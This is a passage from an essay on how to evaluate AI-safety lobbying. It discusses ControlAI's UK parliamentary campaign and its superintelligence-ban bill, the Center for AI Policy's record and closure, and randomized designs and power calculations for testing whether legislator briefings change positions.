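By this measure, ControlAI recruited MPs about as fast as Zero Hour and more slowly than the other two. But MPs already knew about climate change and the European Union, while few had heard of superintelligence in 2024, and ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament. The commitments differed too, since the Big Ask's MPs only had to add their names to a parliamentary motion. All eight campaigns were well known and fairly successful, so they don't indicate how many signatures an ordinary campaign would get.

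Getting a legislator's signature is also far short of passing a law. ControlAI's statement calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" but doesn't name a bill, a threshold or a penalty. Two debates in the House of Lords followed the campaign. In March 2026, Labour MP Alex Sobel and other MPs proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let a minister order data centers or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency.

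In September, Sobel introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI to ban superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). ControlAI's head, Miotti, wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the bill had cross-party support. Within a week, more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back it, but the government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

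The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, its first main debate, for 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* judged the bill unlikely to get much further without government support. Someone who signed the original statement might reject the bill, because a person can want binding rules for powerful AI without wanting a ban. ControlAI's campaign has produced public supporters and a bill but has not persuaded the ministers who control most of Parliament's time.

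### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy reported 406 congressional meetings, 20 events and 46 mainstream media appearances. Its effect on legislation is less clear. None of the three bills it helped edit passed, which Green-Lowe blames on an unusually unproductive Congress. The center also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsoring offices quoted it in their press releases.

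One of the candidates the center endorsed, Republican Tom Kean Jr. of New Jersey, later wrote to the heads of AI companies about their voluntary security commitments. Green-Lowe says the letter echoed language from the center's candidate survey. Shared wording is a useful clue because outsiders can compare the two texts. But Kean and the center could both have picked up the wording from the wider debate, and a member who had pledged to promote AI safety might have written a similar letter anyway.

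In May 2025, the center had about $150,000 left and needed at least $1.6 million a year to keep its staff. Several large funders of AI safety work had turned it down, and it later closed. Green-Lowe says the funders gave no specific criticism. Some said other projects looked more promising, some that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer, and some that third parties had advised against funding the center.

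Critics replied that funders often have private information and seldom publish their criticisms, so donors should be cautious when every major funder has refused. One critic said the center's achievements were hard to verify. A former employee later wrote that it had hired too quickly, put some people in the wrong roles and disagreed internally about its direction. The former employee also thought funders had held advocacy to too high a standard, and admitted that nobody really knew what impact the center had had.

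The closure shows that the center failed to persuade its donors, but is weak evidence about whether the center persuaded Congress. A group can lose its funding while legislators are starting to accept its ideas, or stay well funded for years without changing anyone's position.

### How many briefings to expect per signature

In Zelizer's first experiment, a briefing raised the chance of cosponsorship by 5.4 percentage points. At that rate, one extra cosponsorship took about 19 briefings (1 / 0.054). The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect was 1.1 to 9.6 points, so the true number could be anywhere from about 10 to 91 briefings.

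Each of Zelizer's meetings covered four bills, so 19 briefings took about five meetings, but a campaign with a single bill gets only one briefing from each meeting. If the Center for AI Policy had discussed one bill at each of its 406 meetings and had the same effect, it would have gained about 22 cosponsorships (range roughly 4 to 39). This estimate is probably optimistic, because in later experiments, lobbyists who gave legislators information about their own bills had no detectable effect.

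Checking whether briefings work takes many more legislators. The usual formula for the number needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the cosponsorship rate without a briefing and *p*₂ is the rate with one. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 to 80 percent power, meaning a four in five chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With Zelizer's rates of 8.1 and 13.5 percent, the formula gives about 515 legislators per group, and a common refinement raises this to nearly 520. The two groups would need about 1,040 legislators in total, but Congress has only 535 voting members.

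Even if a campaign briefed a random half of Congress and nobody else lobbied, it would have only about a 52 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as Zelizer's. A null result would therefore be very weak evidence that briefings don't work.

Zelizer eased this problem by assigning several bills to each legislator, which gave him 1,216 legislator-bill pairs to compare. In Congress, a campaign could take 260 offices and four bills, then brief each office on two of the bills at random. That would produce 520 pairs with a briefing and 520 without. Each legislator would appear in both groups, so differences in how many bills members usually sign would matter much less.

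But the four bills would have to be different enough from each other. If a briefing on audits also persuades a member to sign a bill on incident reports, the two groups will look alike even though the briefing worked. The campaign should also brief the same number of offices on each bill, so that one very popular bill doesn't distort the comparison. Even then, the result would mainly apply to those four bills.

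### A test that a campaign could run

A campaign with two lobbyists can't visit every office in the same month, so some members have to wait. If the campaign chooses the order at random, the members who are still waiting can serve as a control group. Suppose it lists 120 House members who are undecided or opposed. Before arranging any meetings, it records each member's position, using dated votes, statements and cosponsorships. It then randomly draws 60 names to invite in the spring and leaves the other 60 until the summer. At the end of June, before inviting the second group, it compares the two groups' positions. The campaign should leave any committee chair whose decision can't wait out of the draw.

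The comparison has to include everyone in the spring group, even members who refused to meet, because dropping them would bring back the selection problem in ControlAI's figures. However, refusals make the effect harder to detect. If only half of the invited members accept, a 5.4-point effect on those who attend becomes an average of 2.7 points across the group. Detecting that would take about 1,800 members per group.

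With 60 members in each group, a campaign could reliably detect only a very large effect, about 19 points. Several campaigns could agree to measure the same outcomes and pool their results, particularly in state legislatures, which together have more than 7,300 members. They should also try to keep close colleagues in the same group. Otherwise a member briefed in the spring might persuade a friend who hasn't been briefed yet, which would make the briefings look less effective than they were.

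Someone outside the campaign should judge members' public statements. The campaign can remove names, dates and groups from the statements, then ask two people to score them separately on a scale from firm opposition to firm support. The scoring rules need to cover vague remarks. For example, a hopeful advocate might count Speaker Mike Johnson's call for "guardrails" as support, even though he wanted them to be voluntary. If the two scorers often disagree, the statements are probably too ambiguous to show a change.

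The campaign should also decide in advance what would count as failure. Lewars recommends that donors and grantees agree on a few outcomes in writing, give each a probability, and score them all every year, including the failures. His firm sells this kind of advice, but the method is easy to try. In 2025, a climate group he worked with gave a 65 percent chance that a bipartisan permitting bill would pass in the current Congress. This forecast is easy to score, but the group would need many more to show that its probabilities are reliable, and the bill's passage wouldn't prove that the group contributed to it.

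An AI campaign might predict a 30 percent chance that, by 30 June, its bill will have at least five more cosponsors from the spring group than from the summer group. It could promise to stop one-on-one briefings if the spring group has no lead by then. But a program as effective as Zelizer's would fail that test by chance about one time in five, even if every member accepted the meeting. Requiring two failures in a row before stopping would reduce that risk to about one in 25.

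The campaign should also write into its plan what would lead it to change the bill instead of the briefing. If most of the skeptics can accurately explain the audit requirement but still reject it for the same reason, the campaign should take that reason to the bill's sponsor before booking more meetings.
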